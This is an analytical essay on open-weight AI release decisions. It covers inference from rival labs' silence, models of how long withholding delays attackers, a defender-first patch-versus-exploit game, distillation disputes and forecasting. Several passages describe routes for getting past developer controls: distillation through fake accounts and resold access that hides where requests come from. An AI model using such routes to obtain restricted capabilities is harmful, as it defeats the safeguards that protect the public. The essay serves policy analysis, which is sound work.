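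Evidence about firms comes from auctions. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) studied the US government's sales of offshore drilling rights near Texas and Louisiana from 1954 to 1970. Companies could commission seismic surveys of a tract before bidding but could not drill. They read the data so differently that the second-highest bid averaged only 56 percent of the highest. The winner has usually made one of the most optimistic estimates, so a company that bids what it thinks a tract is worth will tend to overpay when it wins, which economists call the winner's curse. Being the only lab willing to publish its weights is bad news for the same reason, because that lab has usually made one of the most optimistic judgments about publishing.

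Hendricks and colleagues compared the bids on 1,260 tracts with the tracts' real value, based on what they had produced up to 1991. They concentrated on the twelve largest companies and consortia, which made about 80 percent of the bids. To measure the winner's curse, they compared the average value of tracts on which a company bid a given amount with the average value of those it won at that amount. The difference was $2.7 million on tracts with up to six large potential bidders and $6.1 million on tracts with more than six, in 1982 dollars.

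Most of the companies allowed for the risk that the winning bidder is the one who overestimated a tract's value. Tracts brought in an average of $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties, compared with an average winning bid of $6.2 million. On the more contested tracts, the large companies bid only about a third of what the tracts they won turned out to be worth. The data ruled out a model in which bidders ignore this risk. On the less contested tracts, however, companies that bid high seem to have overestimated what they were buying.

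So large firms can learn to discount their own optimism, but the oil companies had unusually good conditions for learning. They bid on hundreds of tracts with their own money, and drilling soon showed whether a tract held any oil. An AI lab makes only a few major releases a year and may never find out how much harm one of them did, and most of that harm would fall on other people. The auctions are better evidence that a lab can discount its optimism about its profits than that it will do so about the public good.

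Texaco was an exception among the twelve companies. It allowed for neither the winner's curse nor its own general optimism, and the tracts it bid on were worth less on average than its bids. An overconfident bidder loses its own money, but a lab that publishes weights too readily makes that decision for every other lab. In the fifteen-actor example, if one actor always follows its own judgement while the rest publish 15 percent of the time, the chance of a harmful release rises from 43 to 55 percent.

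### Reading another lab's silence

No comparable study has tested whether AI labs draw such inferences, and the jury model leaves out much of their situation. An example with two labs shows what the omissions change. Lab A has a model that its own judgement, right 75 percent of the time, says is safe to publish. Lab B hasn't published a comparable model. Given even odds beforehand, A should estimate

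odds that the release is good = 3 × (chance that B is silent if it is good) / (chance that B is silent if it is harmful).

Suppose B has the same model, is as accurate as A and publishes whenever its judgement is favourable. B's silence then implies an unfavourable judgement, which exactly cancels A's favourable one and leaves A only 50 percent sure. The table shows how the answer changes with what A knows about B.

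| Lab B's situation | B silent if good | B silent if harmful | A's confidence that the release is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model and follows its own judgement | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Has only an even chance of having the model | 62.5% | 87.5% | 68% |
| Has an 80% chance of staying closed for commercial reasons | 85% | 95% | 73% |
| Never publishes weights | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Has judgements that are right 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 25% |
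| Wants to publish, and holds back only on strong evidence of harm | 5% | 37% | 27% |

The last row uses the same bell-curve errors as before and assumes that B publishes unless its estimate is below −1. A lab's silence is a strong warning if it has this much to gain from publishing, but hardly a warning if it earns its money from a closed service.

By this standard, other labs should learn very little about danger from Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max, since its cloud business gave it a sufficient reason. They should learn nothing from Anthropic withholding Claude's weights, because it never publishes its models' weights. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview for general use was more informative, because the company gave up revenue from a service it would normally have sold and cited the danger as its reason. Z.ai had reason to consider that decision before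 it published GLM-5.3, if it knew by then how close the two models were. If Moonshot withheld a finished model, that would be the most informative of all, unless its government had ordered it or its need for revenue had grown.

Oil companies had the same difficulty. Their scouts could see which rivals were surveying an area but not which tracts they had rejected, and some companies surveyed tracts they no longer wanted in order to hide their real interests. Even decades later, Hendricks and colleagues were not confident they could tell companies that had never looked closely at a tract from those that had looked and been disappointed. Outsiders know even less about unreleased AI models, so a lab's estimate of how many others could have published is likely to be rough.

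The jury model assumes that everyone wants the same verdict, and A publishes if the release is more likely to be good than harmful. But if publishing would bring A many customers while others bore most of the harm, A might publish even if it were only 40 percent confident that the release would be good. It would then publish in the first row of the table, where a lab without those incentives would be indifferent, and would still hold back in the last two rows. The inference can restrain a self-interested lab only when the evidence from other labs is strong.

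### When labs decide one after another

Jurors in the jury model vote at the same time, whereas labs release weights months apart. But Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that the model's predictions also hold when jurors vote in turn, as *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* explains. If one release settles the matter, then while the decision is still open, a later lab can observe only that earlier labs haven't released theirs. Seeing this shouldn't change a careful lab's decision, because the lab would have assumed it anyway, knowing that its choice wouldn't matter otherwise.

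Real labs have more to go on than other labs' silence. When Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, rivals and customers could test the model and report what they found. Other labs would learn more from a few published test results than from who had held back. Hosted access doesn't show everything, though, because the host's filters may block the requests that matter.

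The other difference is that one publication doesn't settle the matter completely. If B publishes next month, A's release today still makes the capability public a month earlier. Let s be the share of the full effect that A's release has if B publishes as well. With a good release worth +1 and a harmful one −1, and with B following its own judgement, a favourable A can expect to gain

0.75(0.25 + 0.75s) − 0.25(0.75 + 0.25s) = 0.5s.

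In each bracket, the first number is the chance that B stays silent, in which case A's release has its full effect, and the second is the chance that B publishes. If s is zero, A is indifferent, as in the first row of the table. If s is 0.1, A has a slight reason to publish, because its release does some good even when B also publishes. If s is 1, the two releases have separate effects, and A should follow its own judgement. The inference from silence is therefore strongest when the labs' models are close substitutes.

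Releasing second is easier to justify than releasing first. If A thinks B honestly judged the release acceptable, B's decision raises A's confidence that it is acceptable from 75 to 90 percent if A was in favour, and from 25 to 50 percent if A was against. Once B has published, A's own release also has only the share s of its full effect. But if B published mainly to win customers, A learns little from B's decision and should keep most of any doubts it had.

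Even then, A may decide that its doubts no longer matter much because an equivalent model is already public. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss. The argument is sound only if the second model adds little. That may not have been true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

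## How much delay one developer's refusal buys

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself delays other people only until they find a substitute, meaning another model that is good enough for their purpose, however they get it. An attacker who needs working exploits doesn't need the best model if a weaker one can write them. The delay also varies from person to person. An intelligence service might wait a few months for a substitute that a hospital's two-person security team won't have for years.

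### Adding up the routes

People can get a substitute by developing a model, stealing one, training their own on another model's outputs (distillation), buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for another lab to publish. Commey gives each route a constant rate of success, so that a route with a rate of 0.5 a year takes two years on average. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the expected wait for the first success is

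1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

Commey assumes a total rate of 0.95 a year for a capable attacker. Nobody has measured these rates, and the table's division of the total is only illustrative.

| Route | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Release by the leading open-weight developer | 0.60 |
| Releases by other open-weight developers | 0.15 |
| Distillation | 0.08 |
| Access bought through an intermediary | 0.05 |
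| Own development | 0.04 |
| Theft | 0.03 |
| **Total** | **0.95** |

With all the routes open, the attacker waits an average of 1.05 years for a substitute. If the leading developer stops publishing, the total rate at which substitutes arrive falls to 0.35 per year, and the average wait rises to 2.86 years. The chance that the attacker has a substitute within a year falls from 61 to 30 percent.

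The leader's refusal causes much less delay when another lab is close behind. Suppose a second lab would publish an equivalent model at a rate of 2 a year, on top of everything in the table. The expected wait is then 4.1 months if the leader publishes and 5.1 months if it doesn't, so refusing adds one month instead of nearly two years. The open frontier of 2026 looked more like this case, since its leaders were pivotal only for weeks or months. If the second lab has already announced a release in three months, the leader's refusal can't cause more than three months of delay.

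The wait could be shorter than these figures because attackers may try harder when an easy route closes. In Commey's model, an attacker chooses how much effort to spend on finding a substitute, and that effort is more useful when other sources are scarce. If 0.10 of the original 0.95 came from such effort, the attacker would raise that part to 0.24 after losing the leader's 0.60. The expected wait would then be about 2 years, not 2.86. But other developers learn from the leader's weights, so they would probably slow down too, which would lengthen the wait.

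### Rival releases, bought access and theft

Rival releases give the clearest evidence of the delay. The UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Anthropic's on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. Keeping the Mythos 5 weights closed delayed access to this level of cyber skill by about five months for anyone able to run Kimi.

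Analysts disagree about when an open model is a good enough substitute for a restricted one. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made the question of whether to restrict Mythos irrelevant. Yet Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, on a July incident, found that open-weight models did not yet have that level of cyber skill, and that OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled access to it. Epoch was probably right at the time, but by late August Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting software. A model can also be a good enough substitute for finding security holes but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

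Bought access is quicker because the buyer gets the original model at once. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a joint advisory from three US security agencies in September 2026 described a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models and hide where the requests come from. But the developer's filters still apply, and the developer can close an account it catches, so bought access is more useful for collecting millions of ordinary answers than for attacking a hospital.

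There is less evidence about theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A company with stolen weights would have a finished model and wouldn't need to use trade secrets to build its own. A state that stole weights would have no reason to announce it, so the small number of known cases doesn't show that theft is rare.

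### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation is common and legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

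American complaints are about the scale and the deception. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts. The September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models. It said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than that Beijing directed them.

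China's Commerce Ministry denies the accusations about Kimi K3. Its reply, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The short interval makes it less likely that Chinese labs copied the newest American models, but they could still have learned from older ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, confirms that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. This is also borrowing, but it doesn't require false accounts. The law does little to settle the dispute, because neither country defines distillation clearly enough for a company to sue over it, according to a Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation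 in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

The delay depends on how much time distillation saves. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not the ten-fold needed to offset the frontier labs' advantage. Distillation doesn't take an enormous amount of data; about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller models gain less. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics contest, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its answers scored 72.6 and a 1.5-billion-parameter one 28.9.

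Others think distillation is becoming less important. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that a lab uses the copied answers mainly to start a long process of further training, in which the model increasingly learns by trial and error. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert doubts that Claude Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, because too little time passed between them. But according to Caixin's summary, the September advisory says Moonshot took a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Both could be true if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it.

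So distillation seems to save a competent lab some months of work, but the lab still has to do the rest. Few criminals could use distillation to build a near-frontier model, so it helps them mostly when a lab uses it and then publishes the weights. Adding the distillation rate to the rate of rival releases, as in the table, therefore counts some of the same progress twice.

If a developer keeps its weights closed but sells access, others can still distill the model. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026), calls stopping distillation "nearly impossible" because it requires only queries to the hosted model. Epoch points out that a lab could make distillation much harder by limiting its best model to internal use or selected customers. Withholding the whole model would therefore delay others longer than withholding only the weights, but the lab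 would lose most of the model's revenue.

### Who waits longest

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* considers a lab that already has a dangerous but useful model, and compares what four policies would do for society:

- **Controlled access:** the lab offers the model only as a hosted or restricted service.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model, and the weights become public after a set time.
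- **Safeguarded open weights:** the lab publishes the weights at once, with trained refusals and other default protections.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the lab publishes them at once with few protections.

Three groups use the model. Sophisticated adversaries can look for substitutes and remove safeguards. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers that protect systems.

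Suppose the lab restricts access, and a group finds substitutes at rate λ. If society discounts the future at rate ρ, the group can expect to have the capability for a discounted time of

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Under restriction, a group's discounted time with the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Sophisticated adversaries therefore get more time than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for those adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and the discount rate ρ is 0.35. The adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years and the defenders get 1.90. Both would have had 2.86 if the lab had published at once, so restriction delays the adversaries but delays the defenders more.

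A year from now, publication would add little for a group that would probably have a substitute by then anyway.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year of restriction | Increase if the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to zero | Nearly 100 points |

Defenders gain more from publication than sophisticated adversaries do, as supporters of open weights would expect. But opportunistic adversaries gain the most, because they had no other way to get the capability. The claim that "the bad guys will get it anyway" is therefore true of only some attackers. The ranking can also change with the rate at which each group finds substitutes. If that rate were 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries, the adversaries would gain 3.7 times as much as the defenders.

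### When publishing beats restricting

Commey also derives a threshold above which publication wins. Let H be the discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from today. Let B be the net value of everything else that publication changes, which is the benefit to users and defenders minus opportunistic misuse and any lasting damage. Restriction prevents only the part of H that would occur before those adversaries find a substitute, and in a simplified version of the model that part is ρ/(λ + ρ). Publication is better if

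B > H × ρ / (λ + ρ).

At the baseline rate of 0.95, restriction prevents 27 percent of the harm. If the leading open-weight developer in the earlier example stops publishing, the rate falls to 0.35 and restriction prevents 50 percent. If another lab is close behind, restriction prevents only 11 to 13 percent.

Suppose B is 30 percent of H. Publishing is then the better choice if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate above 0.82 a year, or in less than about 15 months on average. A lab should therefore publish if the rate is 0.95 but not if it is 0.35. One developer's decision to stop releasing weights can therefore make another lab's restraint valuable enough that the other lab should no longer publish.

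Sometimes there is no threshold. If opportunistic misuse and lasting damage outweigh the benefits, B is negative, and restriction is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If B is larger than H, publication is always better.

### 2,048 settings

In the full version of the model, harm grows faster than the adversaries' advantage over defenders. At Commey's baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, but it only narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

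No one knows the right values for the model's inputs, so Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of them and recorded which policy was best for each combination. He then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges of values.

| Best policy | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
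| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares aren't probabilities, because the combinations are spread evenly over ranges Commey chose, regardless of how likely each combination is. The shares also depend heavily on those ranges. Controlled access wins in 7.7 percent of cases with the narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with the wide ones, where it almost ties for first place.

The exercise is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access wins in 25.3 percent of cases when sophisticated adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 percent when they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more. Controlled access wins in 2.5 percent of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2 percent when it is in the highest. In this model, how many amateurs would start using a capability matters at least as much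 as whether China or organised crime would get it anyway, which people debating releases pay much attention to.

These results may overstate how well safeguarded open weights perform. At the baseline, Commey assumes that default protections prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse because casual users won't bother to remove them. But those users can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals. The main ranges go as low as 30 percent and the wide ones as low as 10, which may be closer to the truth for a popular model.

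### Whether a head start works

A defender-first window succeeds only if defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, so selected defenders need almost five months on average. The table shows the formula's results for the three rates at which adversaries found substitutes in the earlier examples.

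| Length of window | Leading developer has stopped (0.35) | Baseline (0.95) | Another lab close behind (2.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 months | 45% | 42% | 34% |
| 168 days | 64% | 58% | 42% |
| 1 year | 83% | 70% | 46% |
| No end | 88% | 72% | 46% |

A short window usually fails because defenders haven't finished, even if adversaries are slow. Moonshot's twelve days of paid access to Kimi K3.1 Pro weren't a true defender-first window, since attackers could buy access too. In a long window, the adversaries' speed matters more. With another lab close behind, extending the window from 168 days to a year adds only four percentage points.

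Any window is nearly useless if defenders are slow. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then works 11 percent of the time, and an endless one works hardly more often. Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that defenders' capacity is limited. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a "Black October" of critical security holes and cites reports that the people who respond to attacks were overstretched. A better tool for finding holes won't protect anyone until somebody has time to fix the holes it finds.

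### A contest between patch and exploit

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, look inside the window. Their game proceeds as follows:

1. The lab announces how many weeks it will give a new model to the defender alone. It can also release the model to both sides at once, or to neither.
2. Each week, the defender and the attacker choose one action at the same time. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from a shipped patch.
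3. Each action succeeds with a probability that depends on the model its user has. Shipping always succeeds.
4. A working exploit does damage every week that the attacker uses it, in proportion to the share of users who have not yet installed the patch.
5. The lab's payoff is the defender's result minus a cost for each week it holds the model back.

Landolt and colleagues solve the contest backwards from its last week for every window length, then pick the length with the highest payoff for the lab. The contest lasts 48 weeks and has up to three flaws. Because companies take about 63 days to fix a known flaw, the researchers assume a patch reaches all users nine weeks after it ships.

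The weekly success rates are the weakest part of the calibration. Nobody can observe them directly, so five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated them from benchmark results. The estimated rate for finding a flaw was 22 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31 percent for Mythos Preview. The corresponding estimates were 14 and 26 percent for writing an exploit, 24 and 31 percent for writing a patch, and 29 and 37 percent for testing the patch.

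These rates determine how long each side would need for a single flaw. An action with a 25 percent chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, and a side's total time is the sum of the times for its steps. The table excludes exploits that the attacker derives from a patch.

| Who has which model | Patch ships after | Exploit works after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
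| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

The attacker has fewer steps, so giving both sides a better model does not help the defender catch up. This is why Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level of capability. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's result barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, the defender's result improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. Withholding the model from both sides also creates no gap.

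How quickly the defender wrote and tested patches affected the outcome more than any of the attacker's skills did. A lab might therefore make better use of its window by helping partners test patches than by helping them find more flaws.

### The case of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 security holes in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues apply their game to this release and find that the best early-access window is 24 weeks. In the game, this window improves the defender's result by 3.48 compared with giving everyone the model at once, and reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

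The case for giving defenders the model first is stronger than the case for a 24-week window. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates within the range of the experts' disagreement, giving defenders the model first was best in 95 percent of draws for this release and at least 80 percent for the three earlier ones they studied. But all five experts were the same language model, so they may share mistakes that their disagreement doesn't reveal. The best length depends on the number of flaws and on a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues had to assume. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks.

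A larger problem is the game's assumption that the attacker stays a generation behind until the lab ends the window. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than 150 days after Glasswing began, so a lab that had planned a 168-day window would have lost most of its lead in exploiting software before the window ended, even if it had released nothing itself.

Fixing a vulnerability can also help an attacker. The game allows for this, and researchers' tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed it. Mozilla's 271 fixes protected users only after they installed them.

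### Putting the two models together

| | Commey | Landolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes from elsewhere | Arrive at random | None |
| Attackers | Sophisticated and opportunistic | One, who only wants to do damage |
| Defence | Finished at one random moment | Find, patch, test, ship, wait for users to install |
| Open weights or hosted service | Treated separately | No distinction |
| Benefits other than security | Included | Left out, apart from the lab's cost of delay |
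| Main inputs | Illustrative assumptions | Partly data, partly a language model's estimates |

Landolt and colleagues explain why a head start helps, but assume that nobody else can end it. Commey's model drops that assumption, though it reduces the work of defence to a single number. At his baseline, there is a 65 percent chance that sophisticated adversaries find no substitute during a 168-day window. The chance falls to 26 percent when another lab is close behind. A lab with a close rival can't count on the later weeks, so it should probably plan for a shorter window and spend more on getting patches installed.

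Neither model has multiple labs each choosing when to publish. Commey counts rivals' releases as part of a fixed rate, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. In reality, the delay from one lab's waiting ends as soon as another capable lab publishes. A lab that expects this has less reason to wait, and if it releases early, it confirms the other labs' expectations.

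The models may also overstate how public-spirited the lab is. Commey discusses private profit but ranks the four policies by their value to society. In the other game, the lab counts the defender's whole gain as its own. A 24-week window lowers the lab's payoff by 1.2 through delay and raises the defender's by 3.48, so a lab that counted less than a third of that gain as its own would rather release the model at once than wait that long. But the models can understate a lab's reasons to wait. A firm like Alibaba, which earns money from its hosted service, may profit from holding back the weights and could describe a sales period as a defender-first window.

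Finally, both models leave out common shocks, single events that change several developers' decisions at once. Adding up the rates assumes that when one route closes, the others stay open. If a government order stopped every open-weight release in the first table, the leader's 0.60 and the other developers' 0.15 would both fall to zero. The total would fall to 0.20 and the expected wait would rise to five years, compared with 2.86 if only the leader stopped. A shock can also shorten the wait, as when a thief posts a frontier model's weights online.

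## Forecasting the next release decision

One developer's refusal might delay others by a month or by years, depending on what rival developers do. Anyone who relies on open weights, or fears them, therefore has to forecast several decisions together. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write a question that a stranger could settle, naming the actor, the capability, what counts as publication and the deadline.
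2. Start from how often similar firms have changed their policy.
3. Adjust for the firm's need for money, changes of leadership, computing power, rivals' releases and official signals.
4. List the events that would change several firms' decisions at once, and give each event its own probability.
5. Combine the firms last.

### A question that can be settled

A useful forecasting question is whether Moonshot will, by 31 December 2027, offer an official public download of the full weights of a model that scores above 337, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, on version 1 of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Asking only whether Moonshot will "stay open" would leave the forecast too vague to settle. The question specifies a version because a revision can change the scores, as happened to Kimi on Artificial Analysis's other index.

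Which skill is measured matters as much. Open models are further behind in cyber skills than on Epoch AI's general index, so a forecast of when they will catch up could be right on one measure and wrong on the other.

Manifold's *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* is a good example of how to define publication. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and this question concerned a large model that Meta had previewed. The rules count only an official download, which excludes API access, private access for partners, leaks and copies on other sites. They also cover a change of name and an official release in compressed form.

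Questions without such rules can fail. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus, covered several years separately. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, but Metaculus annulled the 2026 part before January 1, 2026, so its forecasters got no score.

The Moonshot question still mixes two uncertainties, because the firm might fail to build such a model or build it and withhold it. A forecaster can separate them by asking whether Moonshot will have the model and, if it does, whether it will publish the weights within 90 days. If the chances are 90 and 75 percent, the combined chance is about 68 percent. Most published forecasts predict capability and assume that somebody will publish the weights.

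### How often firms stop publishing

The company cases described earlier give a rough base rate if we also count the months when nothing changed. The table covers January 2025 to early December 2026 and includes the six firms that published their strongest models' weights for at least part of that period. A firm "stopped" when it launched a stronger model without publishing its weights.

| Firm | Months publishing its strongest model | Times it stopped |
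|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 23 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 17 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 16 | 0 |
| Meta | 15 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 11.5 | 2 |
| Baidu | 4.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **87** | **4** |

Four stops in 87 firm-months is a rate of 0.55 per firm per year, which implies a 42 percent chance that a firm publishing its best model today will stop within a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 14 to 76 percent, because there are so few cases. If we count changes in both directions and include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which withheld their best models throughout, there were eight reversals in about 17 firm-years, or 0.46 per firm per year.

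The coding is also debatable. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, from the summer of 2026, counts only Alibaba as having stepped back from open release after opening its flagship. The 42 percent falls to 30 if Baidu's closed Ernie 5.0 isn't counted as a stop, and rises to 51 if Alibaba's first closed Max model, from January 2025, is. The table also omits some steady publishers, such as MiniMax, which appears in the timeline of open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Adding three firms that had published throughout would lower the 42 percent to 27.

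A bigger problem is that the average describes none of the firms well. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which mainly build AI models, never stopped in 56 months, while Meta, Alibaba and Baidu, which have other large businesses, stopped four times in 31. A forecaster should start well below 42 percent for a firm like Moonshot and well above it for one like Alibaba. But the starting estimate for Moonshot should not be zero, because even if the true chance of stopping were nearly 50 percent a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no stops in 56 months.

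### Adjusting for the firm

Suppose Moonshot starts with a 25 percent chance of ceasing to release its weights within a year, which is odds of 1 to 3. Its reported plan to list on the stock exchange gives it more reason to seek service revenue, so one might raise the odds by half. But it has no cloud and too few chips, so it would find it hard to serve everyone itself, and one might then halve the odds to 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance. The multipliers are guesses, but writing them down lets someone else dispute one without rejecting the whole forecast.

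Leadership changes are easy to overrate. Cheung and Wang recount Chinese media reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release all the weights and managers cared more about API revenue. They think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's technology chief. Yet Alibaba's best model was already closed by then, and the company released the weights of a flagship model seven months later. Knowing which side is winning such a dispute seems more useful than knowing who has left. Moonshot has a similar split. Its technicians told The Strategist's author in May that the research team favoured openness because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models.

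A rival's release can push a trailing firm to publish its own weights, as Kimi K3 probably did with Alibaba and Meta. A firm that has just taken the lead has more reason to keep its weights closed.

Official signals deserve the most weight when they name a model. In the cases described earlier, firms kept all six promises to release a named model, counting Alibaba's 19 July announcement that it would open Qwen3.8. That record would justify roughly 90 percent confidence that the next such promise will be kept. Confidence in the promised date should be lower, since OpenAI and Meta were both late.

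Good reporting can help forecasters before a firm says anything definite. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 6 April that Meta planned to eventually open versions of its new models, after holding back some parts and checking for new safety risks. Two days later Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and someone who saw only the launch could easily have concluded that Meta had given up on open weights.

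### Four labs and one shock

Suppose four labs each have a 70 percent chance of continuing to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all four stop is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a common shock, such as a government order, that would stop all four. To keep each lab's overall chance at 70 percent, its chance of continuing without the shock must be 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5 percent. The chance that all four stop is then

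0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125⁴ ≈ 20 percent.

| Labs still publishing | Independent decisions | With a 20% common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 47% |
| 3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 26% | 6% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 20% |

On average, 2.8 labs publish in both cases, so a forecaster who looks only at that average, or at each lab separately, can't tell the cases apart. The shock raises the chance that all four labs continue and also the chance that none does. Someone who needs only one good open model should care mostly about the bottom row, where the two cases differ by a factor of 25.

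Averages over past years miss this risk because the shock may not have happened in those years. In years without it, each lab continues 87.5 percent of the time. A forecaster who took that rate from past years and treated the labs as independent would estimate the chance of all four stopping at about 1 in 4,000.

Adding more labs to the record does little to help estimate the risk of shocks that hit several labs at once. The 87 months in the earlier table come from only 23 calendar months, and a government order would count as one event however many labs it stopped. A shock with a 20 percent chance each year would be absent from a 23-month record about 65 percent of the time. Forecasters can therefore learn a fair amount about individual firms' choices from the record, but they have to estimate common shocks almost entirely from other evidence.

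It also helps to list which labs each shock would affect. A Chinese export rule would affect Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba but not Amazon. Astral Codex Ten expects the American government to "go into panic mode and ban everything" as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax attack kills even two people. A ban could stop Meta and Amazon from releasing weights, but Interconnects argues that another country would then train and release such models anyway. A funding slump could hurt start-ups in several countries without affecting the large companies. Shocks can also prompt labs to release weights, as DeepSeek's R1 did in 2025.

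### Three branches for Chinese policy

For the Chinese labs, the main common shock would be a change in Beijing's export rules, which offered open-source releases automatic licences in the October draft. A short scenario tree for the next year has three branches, all of which concern models above the draft's thresholds for size or ranking:

- **Automatic licences:** officials register releases and let them through.
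- **Review of the strongest models:** officials decide case by case, after an assessment.
- **Closure:** officials bar first publication, by a written rule or by informal pressure.

Smaller models could still come out in all three.

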